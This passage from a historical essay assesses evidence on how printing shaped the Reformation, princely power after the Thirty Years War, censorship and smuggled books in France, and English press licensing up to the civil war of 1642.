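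The raw comparison is misleading because presses went to large cities, and many of Europe's largest cities were in Italy and Spain, where no city in the data changed religion. Among cities of at least 10,000 people, 24.8 per cent of those with a press were Protestant, against 16.5 per cent of those without. Rubin therefore controls for population, access to water, the size of nearby markets, and membership of the Hanseatic League of northern trading towns. He also controls for whether the city had a university or a bishop, whether it was an imperial city or belonged to a lay lord, its distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, and its region. Regions where every city kept or adopted the same religion drop out, which leaves between 200 and 361 cities.

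Rubin then adds distance from Mainz, the instrumental variable Dittmar had used to study city growth. In Rubin's data, doubling that distance lowered a city's chance of having a press by about 13 percentage points. The table gives the estimated effect, in percentage points, of an early press on a city's chance of being Protestant.

| Year | Share of all 756 cities that were Protestant | Effect of a press, controls only | Effect of a press, controls and instrument | Cities in the estimates |
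|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1530 | 11.2% | 0.1 | 52.1 | 200 |
| 1560 | 29.4% | 9.4 | 43.6 | 361 |
| 1600 | 33.9% | 11.0 | 28.7 | 316 |

The version that Rubin published in 2014 puts the effect by 1600 at a minimum of 29 points.

The two estimates for 1530 are very hard to reconcile. Pamphlets should have mattered most in the first years, yet with controls alone a press made no difference. The 52-point effect appears only with the instrument. Rubin's explanation is that presses had gone to literate towns where the Church was strong, and that those towns were slow to leave it, which would hide a real effect. But the controls already include bishops and universities, so any Church influence they miss would have to be enormous to hide an effect that large. For 1600, a formal test detects no difference between the instrumented estimate and the ordinary one. Rubin also reports weaker results from another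 estimation method, which for 1600 gives a negative effect that could be due to chance.

This argument holds only if distance from Mainz affected religion solely through presses. Rubin finds that, after controls, distance does not predict which cities had a bishop, imperial status, Hanseatic membership or access to water, or how far they lay from Wittenberg. He also finds no link between distance and city growth in the fifteenth or sixteenth century, which he takes as reassuring. But this is hard to reconcile with Dittmar's work. If early presses made cities grow, and being near Mainz brought early presses, then cities near Mainz should have grown faster in the sixteenth century, as Dittmar found in his own sample.

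Mainz was also the seat of an archbishop who was one of the seven electors. The archbishop in Luther's day, Albrecht of Brandenburg, issued the instructions for the indulgence campaign that Luther attacked, so nearby cities may have had reasons unrelated to printing to like or resent the Church. Religion also spread between neighbours for political reasons. In *Adopting a New Religion*, Cantoni (2012) finds that a German lord ran less risk in converting if a strong neighbour had already done so, at a time when nobody knew whether the emperor would tolerate it. Rubin's controls for Wittenberg and Zürich deal with part of this, but conversions that spread from other strong territories could still correlate with distance from Mainz. Zhao's warning about false positives from such distance measures also applies here.

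The differences of about ten points in 1560 and 1600 are easier to believe than the instrumented figures, although they too could reflect something unmeasured about the towns that attracted printers. They suggest that the press helped reformers where other conditions were favourable. The evidence is too fragile to support a fifty-point effect, which would make the press close to decisive.

### More printers, more Protestant pamphlets

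A better comparison is between cities that all had printers but differed in how many. In a city with only one shop, the printer had good reason to be careful, because most councils opposed reform at first and were also customers who needed proclamations and forms printed. Where there were several firms, one usually held the council's contract. As far as Dittmar and Seabold can tell, these official printers were not among Luther's early supporters. Their competitors had no such contract to lose and needed something to sell. In Basel, Adam Petri cornered the local market in reforming works. All five of Strasbourg's major firms, including one run by a committed Catholic, printed Protestant texts. A publisher in Erfurt printed both Luther's writings and the papal decree condemning him.

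Around two in five printing cities had only one firm, and in the others printers often agreed not to compete. Those agreements tended to collapse when a master printer died. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* assembles yearly records of more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 European cities between 1454 and 1600. A firm whose owner-manager died printed much less afterwards, but his death drew new firms into the city and left it with more competition. These deaths help researchers separate the effect of competition from that of local attitudes. Cities with many printers may have been unusually open-minded to begin with, but whether a printer died shortly before 1517 had little to do with local opinion of the pope.

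To measure what each city printed, Dittmar and Seabold trained a statistical model on the titles of 459 authors whose religion historians know, then used it to classify the rest. Sixteenth-century titles were long and explicit, and the model classified 86 per cent of the known authors correctly. Dittmar and Seabold then tested whether competition before Luther predicted the religious content of German printing after him.

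Protestant ideas spread more in cities where several printers were competing just before 1517, according to a research summary in LSE Business Review. These cities were also more likely to pass laws committing them to public schooling and welfare. The results hold in an analysis that uses printers' deaths to isolate chance variation in competition. One additional firm also cut local book prices by a quarter, which gave printers another reason to look for something their rivals did not sell. An earlier version of the research, *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), found the largest effects in cities where rulers had the most legal power over the inhabitants.

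This is stronger evidence than anything based on distance from Mainz, but it holds only if whatever killed the printer did not also change the town's religion, and a plague might have done both. It also compares more competition with less, so it doesn't show how the Reformation would have gone without printing. Still, the finding fits what we know of the printers, most of whom would print for either side. A council could pressure one printer through his contract, but it had much less control over four or five.

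The new city laws outlasted the pamphlets, and Dittmar and Meisenzahl find in *Public Goods Institutions, Human Capital, and Growth* that cities that adopted these laws went on to train and attract more educated people and to grow faster. In these cities, the Reformation broke the Church's hold and gave the council more responsibilities and more capable people to carry them out.

### What rulers gained

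Rulers had material as well as religious reasons to join the Reformation. Before it, a prince had to give the Church a great deal in return for its endorsement. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2018), in *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, argue that the Reformation gave rulers a second source of endorsement. Protestant preachers needed protection, so they accepted much less in return. They were prepared to let a prince take the monasteries, which a Catholic bishop could not agree to without contradicting his own Church's teaching. A Protestant prince also took over the supervision of the clergy in his territory, so the people who endorsed his rule now, in effect, worked for him.

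Cantoni and colleagues find that secular rulers acquired enormous amounts of monastic property, above all in Protestant regions. Graduates of Protestant universities turned from Church careers to administration, and students moved from theology to law and the arts. Building records from more than 2,000 German towns show that new construction similarly shifted from churches to palaces, courts, town halls and customs houses, again most of all in Protestant territories. Catholic rulers whose lands bordered Protestant ones took part in this shift more than those further away, presumably because the Church needed to avoid losing them too.

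The two groups of territories had shown no difference in these trends before 1517, and the results are almost the same for small towns alone, so they are not driven only by a few lively cities. Cantoni and colleagues also look at territories that changed religion because an unexpected succession brought in a new ruler. The timing of these conversions had nothing to do with the local economy, and the same changes followed. This is good evidence that the Reformation itself moved money and trained people into government. None of these tests directly measures the effect of printing. The most likely link is that cheap pamphlets turned a theological dispute into a popular movement, which made a break with Rome look safe enough for a prince to try.

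City councils made similar calculations. About 50 of the 65 imperial cities accepted the Reformation, at least for a time. Some councillors wanted Church property, others were devout, and others feared the crowds that preachers drew. In the Hanseatic towns of the north, the citizens who supported reform most strongly were prosperous but had little say in government, and they saw a chance to challenge those who held power.

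### The Peasants' War and the peace of 1555

From 1524 to 1526 peasants and some townspeople rebelled across most of Germany except Bavaria. The best-known statement of their grievances, the Twelve Articles, appeared in southern Germany early in 1525. In it the rebels demanded that each village choose its own pastor, that serfdom end, and that rents and labour services be limited, and they offered to drop any demand that scripture contradicted. Printers in many towns produced more than twenty editions within months, so rebels who had never met could adopt the same programme.

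The peasants' grievances predated the Reformation pamphlets. Peasants had rebelled in Württemberg in 1514, before Luther was widely known outside Wittenberg. But the pamphlets helped to connect local revolts and to justify them with the Bible. Luther rejected the peasants' case but urged the lords to settle peacefully. Then in May 1525 he published a ferocious pamphlet telling the princes to strike the rebels down, which they did. Estimates of the dead run as high as 100,000.

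Luther and the peasants both had printers, but only Luther survived. Frederick had protected him from the start, while the peasants, like the Chinese sects, had no prince on their side. After 1525 rulers of both faiths became much less tolerant of radical print. Territories throughout the empire issued decrees against the Anabaptists, who rejected infant baptism and whom many rulers blamed for sedition. *Reformation Nuremberg* describes a city leading the way towards Lutheranism in 1524 and 1525 while under threat from the emperor and the Church and under pressure from radicals. When Hans Hergot, a Nuremberg printer, distributed a pamphlet in Duke George's lands advocating common property, the duke had him beheaded in Leipzig in 1527. Rulers could be savage inside their own borders, but they could not shut a shop in another ruler's territory.

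Charles V eventually crushed an alliance of Protestant princes and cities in battle in 1547, but as Pettegree points out, he still could not restore Catholic worship in places that had reformed. The Peace of Augsburg ended the attempt in 1555 by letting each prince choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory. Subjects who objected could sell their property and leave. In some cities, Catholics and Lutherans had to share churches and public offices.

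The evidence that printed matter contributed to this lasting split is as good as any from the period, and includes the emperor's ban and the replies of Luther's opponents. By 1600 about 71 per cent of the German-speaking cities in Rubin's data were Protestant. The peace did, however, settle who was responsible for religion, and a prince could now expel readers from his own territory even if he could not control what people read in the next one.

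### War and the stronger prince

The peace left out the followers of John Calvin, whose version of Protestantism was spreading fast, and its rules on Church lands were open to dispute. In 1618 a revolt in Bohemia set off the Thirty Years War, which drew in all the major powers of the continent. As the war went on, religion mattered less and the rival ambitions of outside powers mattered more. At its height about 300,000 soldiers were under arms, and they lived off whatever district they were in. The small town of Kitzingen, which lay on a Swedish army's route, had to pay contributions that amounted to a 1,000 per cent increase on its peacetime taxes.

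Bosshart and Weigand (2025), in *Crisis, State Capacity, and the Rise of Autocracy*, study how the Thirty Years' War affected government. Before the war, many princes had to negotiate taxes with the Estates, regional parliaments of nobles, towns and sometimes clergy. The Estates often collected the money and paid the troops themselves. Bosshart and Weigand follow 2,230 towns in 478 states from 1500 to 1789 and compare the 863 towns where troops were present during the war with the rest, before and after 1618.

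The two groups had been on similar paths until then. Afterwards, a town that had seen troops was 10.7 percentage points more likely to have lost its parliament (the sample average over the whole period was 16 per cent) and 6.1 points more likely to have a record of direct taxes imposed by the ruler (the average was 7 per cent). The number of military officers and other notable soldiers born there roughly doubled relative to the average.

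Armies chose their routes and may have preferred towns that were already different. Bosshart and Weigand therefore use the shortest paths between the fortresses that commanders wanted to reach, reasoning that a village on the way had done nothing to attract an army. They also adjust for places that almost any campaign would have passed through. To do this, they use secret letters and other military papers to reconstruct 307 troop movements that commanders considered or planned but never carried out. After his victory at Breitenfeld in 1631, for example, the Swedish king nearly marched on Vienna but turned towards southern Germany. This method raises the estimated effect on parliaments from 10.7 points to 64. They suggest that the method picks out remote towns, which an army's arrival changed most. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a sixfold increase is a lot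 to explain in this way. The 2,230 towns also belonged to only 128 parliamentary districts, so there were far fewer separate parliaments to lose than the number of towns suggests.

Their account of how it happened is convincing. A commander who let his men plunder a district fed them for a few weeks but ruined it for the next army, which might be his own. If the local ruler's officials collected a regular tax instead, the troops had food and the town was less likely to be burned. Both the commander and the town therefore had an interest in giving the ruler more power, and the effects were indeed larger where the army and the ruler were allies. The tax officials stayed after the soldiers left. In Brandenburg-Prussia, the Estates had been central to government before the war. When Frederick William I came to the throne in 1713, he had a large army and the taxes to pay for it, both established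 only a generation earlier.

At this stage, printing served the rulers. Princes had dismissed the parliaments that used to endorse their taxes, so they needed some other claim to obedience. Bosshart and Weigand collected the titles of more than 863,000 publications from German-speaking Europe and a catalogue of over 280,000 printed portraits. After 1618, towns that had seen troops produced more works whose titles presented the ruler in a military setting, and more engraved portraits of rulers and their officials. Princes also argued in print that necessity knows no law, which could justify keeping an emergency tax.

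Nobody knows how well the propaganda worked. A count of portraits shows what printers made, and perhaps what customers or courts would pay for, but not whether the portraits made taxpayers more accepting of their taxes. Rulers also interfered directly, for instance by appointing a town's mayor, and more of the local nobility took up military careers. Tax officials and soldiers probably did more than engravers to keep these governments in power. Still, printers, whose trade had helped break the Church's authority a century earlier, were now producing publicity for princes without any new technology.

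Some parliaments survived. Subjects could sue their own ruler in the Imperial High Court, which was part of the same loose empire that had failed to stop Luther. The court could not enforce its judgments itself and relied on its reputation. Yet in towns that had sued their ruler there between 1600 and 1618, the arrival of troops raised the chance of losing the parliament by only about 3 percentage points, compared with 12.5 in towns that had not.

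## France: licensing, smuggled books and two breakdowns

The king of France was in a much stronger position than the Holy Roman Emperor. His courts had authority throughout the kingdom, most of its printers worked in Paris and Lyon, and he had a very good bargain with the Catholic Church. Under the Concordat of Bologna, which Francis I agreed with the pope in 1516, the king chose France's bishops. The Church kept its enormous landholdings free of ordinary taxes and voted him a "free gift" of money instead. It was also his main source of legitimacy. It crowned him in a ceremony much like the consecration of a bishop and taught his subjects that God had given him the right to rule.

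Sasaki (2023), in *Weak States and Hard Censorship*, argues that the crown's alliance with the Church forced it to treat an attack on the Church as an attack on itself. The crown's controls on books grew out of the same alliance. Since 1275 the theologians of the University of Paris, known as the Sorbonne, had supervised the city's booksellers, originally to keep errors out of Latin Bibles. When Luther's works arrived, the theologians drew up lists of condemned titles and sent men to search the print shops. A royal decree of 1566 required every new book to carry a licence and the printer's name and address. In May 1571 Charles IX's Edict of Gaillon recognised the book trade as a guild. The crown protected authorised printers and booksellers, who in return pledged loyalty and agreed to watch for heresy, sedition and libel on its behalf.

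A licence could come with a privilege, the exclusive right to print a text for a number of years. The holder of a privilege lost money to every pirated edition, so he had a reason to report illegal printers. But by the time the edict appeared, France had been fighting a civil war on and off for nine years.

### Geneva, Neuchâtel and the Wars of Religion

Luther's first French followers could not put his name on a title page, so printers disguised translations of his works as ordinary Catholic devotional books. According to Pettegree, they did this so well that scholars have only recently recognised some of them. It was safer to print abroad. Guillaume Farel, a French preacher, established Protestant worship in Neuchâtel in 1530 and in Geneva in 1535, both French-speaking towns just beyond the border. In October 1534 sympathisers in Paris and several other towns put up posters attacking the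 Mass, reportedly including one on the door of the king's bedchamber. A printer in Neuchâtel had produced them. Francis I had heretics burned and, in January 1535, banned all printing in his kingdom. He dropped the ban within weeks, and it could not have stopped the press in Neuchâtel.

Geneva became the centre of French Protestantism under John Calvin, a refugee from France, and pedlars carried baskets of Genevan books across the mountains. Then Henry II died in 1559 after a jousting accident, leaving young sons, and the great noble families, some of them now Protestant, fought for control of the court. As the government's control weakened, Protestants set up presses inside France. Geneva had dominated Protestant printing in French until 1560, but Benedict (2010), reviewing *The French Book and the European Book World*, reports that over the decade after 1561–62 more than four in five such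 books were printed in the kingdom. In Caen, printers left their names off Calvinist books but used type that local readers would have recognised. Pettegree suggests that this let the magistrates claim not to know who was responsible. Walsby (2023), in *The French book world at the beginning of the Wars of Religion*, finds that the polemics of these years created new printing centres at the expense of the old ones.

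The wars began in 1562, after the duke of Guise's men massacred a Protestant congregation at Vassy. Despite the resemblance so far to Germany forty years earlier, Pettegree and Hall (2004), in *The Reformation and the Book*, conclude that France departed from the German pattern "in almost every particular". Germany had an unusually dense and scattered network of presses and plenty of artists to illustrate pamphlets. France had far fewer artists, so French Protestants relied more on songs. The Lyon printer Jean Saugrain specialised in anti-Catholic songs much more violent than anything Geneva published.

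French Catholics also replied to Protestants in French, whereas the Church in Germany had been reluctant to use German. Pettegree and his students searched 300 provincial libraries for pamphlets. In a lecture that Fordham University reported, he said that Catholic works outnumbered Protestant ones in every year of the wars except 1561 and 1562. Catholic writers identified their Church with France itself and accused Protestants of sedition, orgies and child sacrifice. The count may exaggerate the Catholic lead, because it depends on which works survived and officials had destroyed Protestant books for decades. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that print naturally favoured Protestants.

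The Catholic pamphlets were not royal propaganda. Catherine de' Medici, who governed for her young son Charles IX, wanted to end the conflict by allowing Protestants some public worship. Pettegree thinks that by 1563 the Catholic press had helped to ruin this policy. Racaut's (2009) study of the Paris printer Nicolas Chesneau shows that the cardinal of Lorraine used French books to promote his own programme of reform, often against the wishes of the crown, the university and the city's high court. The crown could hardly ban books that defended the Church, because the Church had crowned the king.

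In 1588 the Catholic League, an armed alliance that opposed any concession to Protestants, drove Henry III out of Paris. He had its leader murdered that December. In January 1589 the Sorbonne, which had compiled the crown's lists of banned books, declared that his subjects no longer owed him obedience. Paris printers issued hundreds of pamphlets against him, and in August a friar stabbed him to death. His heir, Henry IV, was a Protestant who had to convert to Catholicism before he could enter Paris. The Edict of Nantes ended the wars in 1598 by giving Protestants limited rights.

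France counts as fractured in these years. Noble armies did the fighting, and print neither raised nor paid them. But the bans, replies and counter-replies show that both sides took print seriously, and Catholic print made it harder for the crown to compromise. The king depended on one church for his legitimacy, so he was in trouble when its supporters decided he was not Catholic enough.

### Licensing the printers

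In the seventeenth century the crown relied less on theologians and more on its own officials to control printing. It had good reason to, since opponents had published more than a thousand pamphlets during a quarrel between Louis XIII and his mother in the 1610s, and rebel nobles had their own printers during the Fronde, the revolts of 1648 to 1653. In 1667 Louis XIV's minister Colbert banned anyone from opening a print shop in the provinces without royal approval. The government cut the number of shops in Paris to 36, set a quota for every town in 1704, and lowered the quotas in 1739 and 1759. *Licensing Loyalty* (McLeod, 2011) puts the total at roughly 310 authorised printers in the whole kingdom.

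Her account of an appointment in Dijon shows how the system worked. In October 1780 Antoine-Marie Defay applied for the place his widowed mother was giving up. Examiners asked him about forty questions, starting with what a printing house was, and watched him set and proof a page. They then called several times at the door for other candidates, but there were none. Nobody had doubted that Defay would get the job. He sent Versailles his baptismal record and testimonials from his priest and the head of police. He also promised 600 livres, half of which went into a fund that paid the inspector of the book trade.

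Printers supported this system because a licence gave them a local monopoly and often made them rich. McLeod shows that they lobbied for stricter rules and warned ministers that unlicensed rivals endangered the throne and public morals. The government had few police, so it relied on printers for much of the supervision of their own trade, as England's government relied on a guild of London printers. Officials punished offenders directly, with fines, suspension or expulsion from the trade, and the burning of printers stopped.

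The number of royal censors grew from fewer than ten before 1660 to 178 by the Revolution. The director of the book trade sent each manuscript to a specialist, who advised him whether to allow it. Between 1700 and 1715 nearly half of the 6,017 manuscripts in one set of records concerned religion, and on average censors rejected 13 per cent of those. If a censor did not want to endorse a book but saw no great harm in it, the director could grant "tacit permission", which let a printer publish the book without an exclusive right to it. Malesherbes, who ran the office from 1750 to 1763, granted such permissions freely. He remarked that anyone who read only legal books would be a century behind the times.

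### Smugglers and inspectors

French licences had no force in Neuchâtel, Geneva, Amsterdam or London, where publishers printed whatever French readers would buy. The best-documented of these firms is the Société typographique de Neuchâtel (STN). To hide a forbidden book, a publisher could mix its loose sheets with those of a harmless one, since inspectors rarely looked beyond the title. Otherwise, teams of porters carried the books over mountain paths at night and risked prison if caught. One customer, a lawyer in Troyes who called himself De Mauvelain, first wrote to the STN about publishing his own work. He then began ordering banned books as a favour to friends, and eventually became something close to a dealer.

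In 1757, after a man stabbed Louis XV, a royal declaration threatened death for writing or printing attacks on religion, but the courts hardly ever applied it. Sasaki argues that weak states censor harshly because their legitimacy is vulnerable. A ruler with few police and officials has little but legitimacy to rely on, so a book that discredits the Church makes every royal order harder to enforce. Severe penalties also have a simpler explanation, which is that a state that catches few offenders needs heavier penalties to deter them. If the authorities catch one smuggler in fifty instead of one in two, the penalty has to be 25 times as heavy to keep the expected punishment the same.

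If the legitimacy argument is right, inspectors should have been especially keen to seize books about religion. Sasaki tested this with 1,413 banned titles and about 1,700 confiscations, mostly at the Paris customs, where a law of 1744 required officials to inspect all incoming books. The data combine a catalogue of illegal books based on the STN's records with a list of works that the customs stopped. Sasaki searched the titles for words related to religion or the state, and recorded the place of publication given on the title page and whether the author was a well-known Enlightenment writer.

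Contrary to expectation, religious and political words in a title mostly made confiscation less likely. A religious word lowered the chance by about 28 percentage points among books published before Malesherbes left office in 1763, and by about 11 points among later books. Words such as "monarchy" or "nation" lowered it by 40 points in the earlier period and raised it by about 3 in the later one. A famous author raised it by about 13 points, or 8 for Voltaire, whom Sasaki counted separately. Sasaki suggests that a busy inspector could judge a book faster by its author than by its title.

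This undermines the claim that customs officials were mainly defending the Church, but it is a weak test of the wider idea. Every book in the data was already illegal, so the figures cannot show whether religion got books banned. The customs list contains books that officials stopped, while the STN catalogue includes many they missed, so any difference between the kinds of book in the two lists could look like a decision by inspectors. Data from one country also cannot show whether weak states censor more harshly than strong ones. The change in punishments over time gives the idea a little more support, since the crown burned printers when it could barely supervise them and usually fined them once it had a list of all 310.

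### Did forbidden books bring down the monarchy?

The historian Robert Darnton argued in *The Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France* (1995) that smuggled books undermined the monarchy's legitimacy. He catalogued 720 illegal works and sampled French dealers' orders to the STN for 28,212 copies between 1769 and 1789. About three in ten of these copies concerned religion, as many dealt with politics and current affairs, a quarter were philosophy and an eighth were about sex. Darnton thought scandalous accounts of Louis XV and his mistresses did as much damage as the philosophers. He argued that they made the king look ridiculous and his government despotic, so few educated subjects wanted to save the monarchy when the crisis came.

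An earlier search for revolutionary reading, Daniel Mornet's 1910 survey of private libraries, found almost no copies of Rousseau's *Social Contract* (Burrows, 2023). But owners had good reason to leave illegal books out of their library catalogues, so a smuggler's order book was a sensible place to look next.

The STN's records may still be misleading. Burrows and Mark Curran later put the firm's entire trade into a database, and Curran's *Beyond the Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France* (2013) concludes that its order books are an unreliable guide to what French readers wanted. Over 90 per cent of the works it sold came from its own presses or elsewhere in French-speaking Switzerland. It handled no copies of one notorious attack on Louis XV's court, published in 1771, until 1790. Its business also shrank in the period when, on Darnton's argument, it should have grown. The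 firm sold 13,601 copies of Voltaire's works in the 1770s and 1,954 in the 1780s, and only four of the dealers in Darnton's sample wrote to it after 1785. In 1783 the government had ordered importers to send all foreign books through Paris for inspection. FBTEE's *The Illegal Book Trade Revisited*, which sets out plans for further research with the same database, mentions some evidence that the government, in its last years, was succeeding against the illegal trade. Other smugglers may have taken over the business, but the monarchy may have fallen while its censorship was improving.

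Sasaki (2025), in *Printed Drug*, tried to measure the books' effect directly. For each French town, Sasaki divided the number of copies ordered by dealers in each of twenty major bookselling cities by the square of the travel time in days. An order for 900 copies counts as 900 in a town one day away, 225 at two days and 100 at three. Sasaki then averaged the results for the towns in each of 87 départements, the districts that the revolutionaries created, and compared these averages with the numbers of people who fled France after 1789 or were sentenced to death by the revolutionary courts.

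After controlling for literacy, terrain, trade and distance from Paris and Neuchâtel, each extra hundred copies was associated with about ten more noble émigrés. A département with one standard deviation more books would have had about 58 more noble émigrés, compared with an average of 210. The link with clergy emigration is weaker, at about six per hundred copies, and its statistical significance is borderline at best. The strictest set of tests includes a clear result for the clergy, but every figure in that column duplicates the column for nobles, so it looks like a copying error. There is no link with emigration among the upper middle class and, after the controls, none with death sentences in any group.

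Sasaki takes this as support for Darnton, because it suggests that disaffected noble readers did not stay to defend the old order. But most nobles who emigrated were afraid of the Revolution, and many joined armies to fight it, so they are strange evidence that books had turned readers against the king. The figures are also totals, and Sasaki allows for how fast towns had grown but not for how many nobles lived in each département. A département with more nobles would have had more buyers of expensive books and more people to flee.

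Historians who stress debt and taxation have firmer evidence. By the 1780s taxes took 25 to 30 per cent of average income, according to NBER's *Taxation and the Origins of the French Revolution*, and nobles and clergy were largely exempt. *Extractive Taxation and the French Revolution* (Giommoni, Loumeau and Tabellini, 2026) finds that the most heavily taxed quarter of districts had more than twice as many riots between 1750 and 1789 as the least taxed quarter. It also compares neighbouring communities on either side of old internal borders where the salt tax and customs duties changed abruptly. Soil, literacy, wheat prices and the circulation of Enlightenment ideas were much the same on both sides, but the high-tax side had more riots. The difference appeared in the 1760s, peaked in the 1780s and came entirely from riots about taxes. Deputies from heavily taxed areas were later more likely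 to vote for the king's execution.

Taxes alone do not explain the timing, because the overall burden had changed little since 1760. Giommoni and colleagues find that hot summers, which damaged harvests, increased riots more on the high-tax side, and that the effect of the borders was concentrated in areas with higher book sales and more subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, the Enlightenment reference work. Literacy made no comparable difference. Areas that bought many books may have been unusual in other ways, and the books were not necessarily forbidden ones. Still, this evidence supports a moderate version of Darnton's argument better than the émigré figures do. People had paid the salt tax for centuries, and reading about equality before the law may have helped persuade them that it was unjust.

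Readers were certainly interested in public finance. In 1781 the finance minister, Jacques Necker, published the royal accounts, which had always been secret, and claimed a surplus by leaving out most of the cost of war. BSECS's *French Book Trade database*, a review for the British Society for Eighteenth-Century Studies, notes that pamphlets about this made up five of the STN's six best-selling titles in Dijon, where Defay had just received his licence. (The firm never sent more than a hundred copies of any book there.)

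By 1788 debt payments made up about half of royal spending. To raise new taxes and loans, the crown needed the parlements, high courts whose judges owned their offices, to register its edicts. The parlements refused and demanded a meeting of the Estates General, a national assembly that had last met in 1614. The licensed printers were not much help to the crown. McLeod finds that their loyalty had already failed between 1770 and 1774, when the chancellor Maupeou tried to break the parlements, and failed again from 1787. They had become wealthy members of the provincial elite, often with close ties to the judges. The parlements had printers in French towns on their side, as the Sorbonne had when it turned against the king in the sixteenth century.

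In July 1788 the government invited the public to advise it on how the Estates General should meet, and writers responded with thousands of pamphlets. These pamphlets are much better evidence that print played a part in the collapse than the smuggled books are, because they dealt directly with who should hold power and drew printed replies within weeks. The licensing rules were still in force when the Estates General opened in May 1789, and the Revolution then ended them.

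## England: press control before and after the collapse of 1641

England's licensing system broke down in 1641, and by August 1642 the king and Parliament were at war. Parliament restored licensing. It then let the system lapse in 1695, almost a century before the French Revolution abolished licensing in France, and no civil war followed.

### A guild with a monopoly

The English crown controlled printers cheaply because a guild did most of the policing. In 1557 Queen Mary I gave a charter to the Stationers' Company, which brought together London's printers, booksellers and bookbinders. From then on, only members and holders of a special crown grant could print anything for sale in England. A member who wanted to publish a text got permission from the Company's wardens and entered the title in its register, and no other member could then print it. The stationers had good reason to search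 shops for illegal copies, because illegal printers were also their competitors. The Company's own court fined offenders. In December 1557 Robert Caley had to pay four shillings for printing a book without the wardens' permission.

Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, doubts the simple explanation, accepted by many historians, that Mary gave the stationers their monopoly in return for censorship. Mary did complain of "seditious and heretical books" in the charter's preamble, but the guild had already asked Henry VIII for a charter in 1542, so the idea was not hers. Her Protestant successor, Elizabeth I, confirmed the charter in 1559 with its promise to defend Catholic doctrine still in it, which suggests that nobody regarded it mainly as a religious measure. Hardly any books went to an official censor, either. Of about 1,600 titles that stationers registered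 between 1557 and 1571, only about fifty had a recorded licence, nearly all from the bishop of London or the archbishop of Canterbury. The share with Church approval rose to 42 per cent in the 1580s, but by then many books never reached the register.

The government relied on proclamations and treason laws against books that seriously alarmed it. The printing monopoly helped the crown by keeping the trade small and nearly all in one city, and by giving its members a reason to inform on outsiders.

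The strictest version of this arrangement was a July 1637 decree of Star Chamber, a court of royal councillors and senior judges that sat without a jury. Rushworth's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637* gives the full text. The court named twenty master printers, besides those of the king and the universities, and allowed most of them no more than two presses. Each had to post a £300 bond guaranteeing that he would print only licensed work. Only four men could cast type. Carpenters had to tell the Company before building a press, as did landlords before letting a cellar to a printer. Judges licensed law books, secretaries of state licensed history and politics, and the archbishop or the bishop of London licensed most of the rest. The licenser kept a copy of the manuscript so that the printer could not slip in changes. Anyone who ran an unauthorised press faced the pillory and a whipping through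 the streets.

The judges blamed much of the "secret Printing in Corners" on unemployed workmen, so they ordered master printers to take on any qualified man the Company sent them, even if they didn't need him. Mendle (1995), in *De facto freedom, de facto authority*, thinks this clause was probably a response to the case of William Prynne, Henry Burton and John Bastwick, three Puritan critics of the bishops. London printers had produced a small part of their work, and an executioner had cut off the three men's ears less than two weeks before the decree.

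Historians disagree about whose idea the 1637 Star Chamber decree was. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637*, cites one historian of the Stationers' Company who has no doubt that the stationers promoted it, and another who finds that all but two of its provisions served their monopolies. Clegg (2009), in *The printers and press control in the 1630s*, points to economic strains inside the Company and to the arrival of printed news, which needed closer supervision.

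### The presses the Company missed

Illegal printing survived these controls. *Illicit Printing in Early Modern England, 1588-1637* (Clayton 2022) describes a durable network of printers and smugglers on both sides of the North Sea, with connections to political groups in England and abroad. The Netherlands supplied English Puritans with banned books, as Neuchâtel later supplied French readers. When war broke out in Germany, book imports from the Continent rose from about 31 titles a year to 59 in 1621.

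Harsh punishments could also win sympathy for the offender. In 1579 John Stubbes published a pamphlet against Elizabeth's plan to marry a Catholic French duke. A jury refused to convict him, so the government used a different law and had his right hand cut off in Westminster. The historian William Camden, who was there, wrote that Stubbes took off his hat with his left hand and cried "God save the Queen", while the crowd stood silent.

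Clayton argues that illegal pamphlets taught readers to see politics as a struggle against conspirators, and that this greatly affected how the public viewed the early Stuart kings. The pamphlets repeatedly described politics this way, but it is much harder to know how many readers they persuaded.

### Counting the surge

Healey (2023), in *The Blazing World*, counts just over 600 surviving titles a year for the 1630s, 848 for 1640 and 2,042 for 1641. Hodder Education's *The printing press* gives 6,000 for the 1630s, which must be the total for the decade and so agrees with Healey's average. Clegg (2009), in *The end of censorship*, quotes the historian David Cressy's figures of 2,177 items for 1641 and 4,188 for 1642, taken from the English Short Title Catalogue, the standard list of early English printing. English printers did not reach the 1642 peak again until the eighteenth century.

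The two figures for 1641 differ by about 7 per cent. Dating may explain some of the gap, because the English year then began on 25 March, so a Commons order of January 1642 is dated 1641. On either count, output was about two and a half times that of 1640.

These figures exaggerate the growth in printing. A printer who puts aside a book of sixty sheets can use the same paper and labour to print sixty pamphlets of one sheet each, and the catalogue then lists sixty titles instead of one. The London bookseller George Thomason's collection is an even worse guide. According to Hill's *The printing explosion 1640-1660*, it has 22 items from 1640 and 721 from 1641, but Thomason only started collecting towards the end of 1640.

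### The order of events

Clegg notes that most historians have attributed the surge in printing to the end of royal censorship, but D. F. McKenzie and Sheila Lambert, who both studied the book trade closely, have questioned how much difference it made. The chronology helps settle part of this disagreement. Most of its entries about the press come from Mendle.

| Date | Politics | The press |
|---|---|---|
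| April–May 1640 | Charles I calls his first Parliament for eleven years and dissolves it after three weeks | The decree of 1637 is in force |
| August 1640 | A Scottish army, resisting Charles's changes to its Church, defeats his troops and takes Newcastle | Scottish declarations circulate in England |
| November 1640 | Charles has to call another Parliament, which frees Burton and Prynne and arrests his chief minister, Strafford | Critics of the bishops begin to publish more openly |
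| March 1641 | Archbishop Laud goes to the Tower, and Strafford's trial begins | The Company complains of unlicensed pamphlets, and the Lords authorise it to search |
| July 1641 | Parliament abolishes Star Chamber and High Commission, the Church's highest court | The Commons order stationers to know who wrote and supplied their texts |
| October–November 1641 | Catholics rebel in Ireland, and the Commons narrowly pass the Grand Remonstrance, a list of complaints against Charles's government | The Company reports a secret press in Holborn, and weekly news pamphlets begin |
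| January 1642 | Charles fails to arrest five members of the Commons and leaves London | The Commons require printers to have the author's consent and print his name |
| August 1642 | Charles raises an army, and the war begins | The year's output is heading for 4,188 titles |

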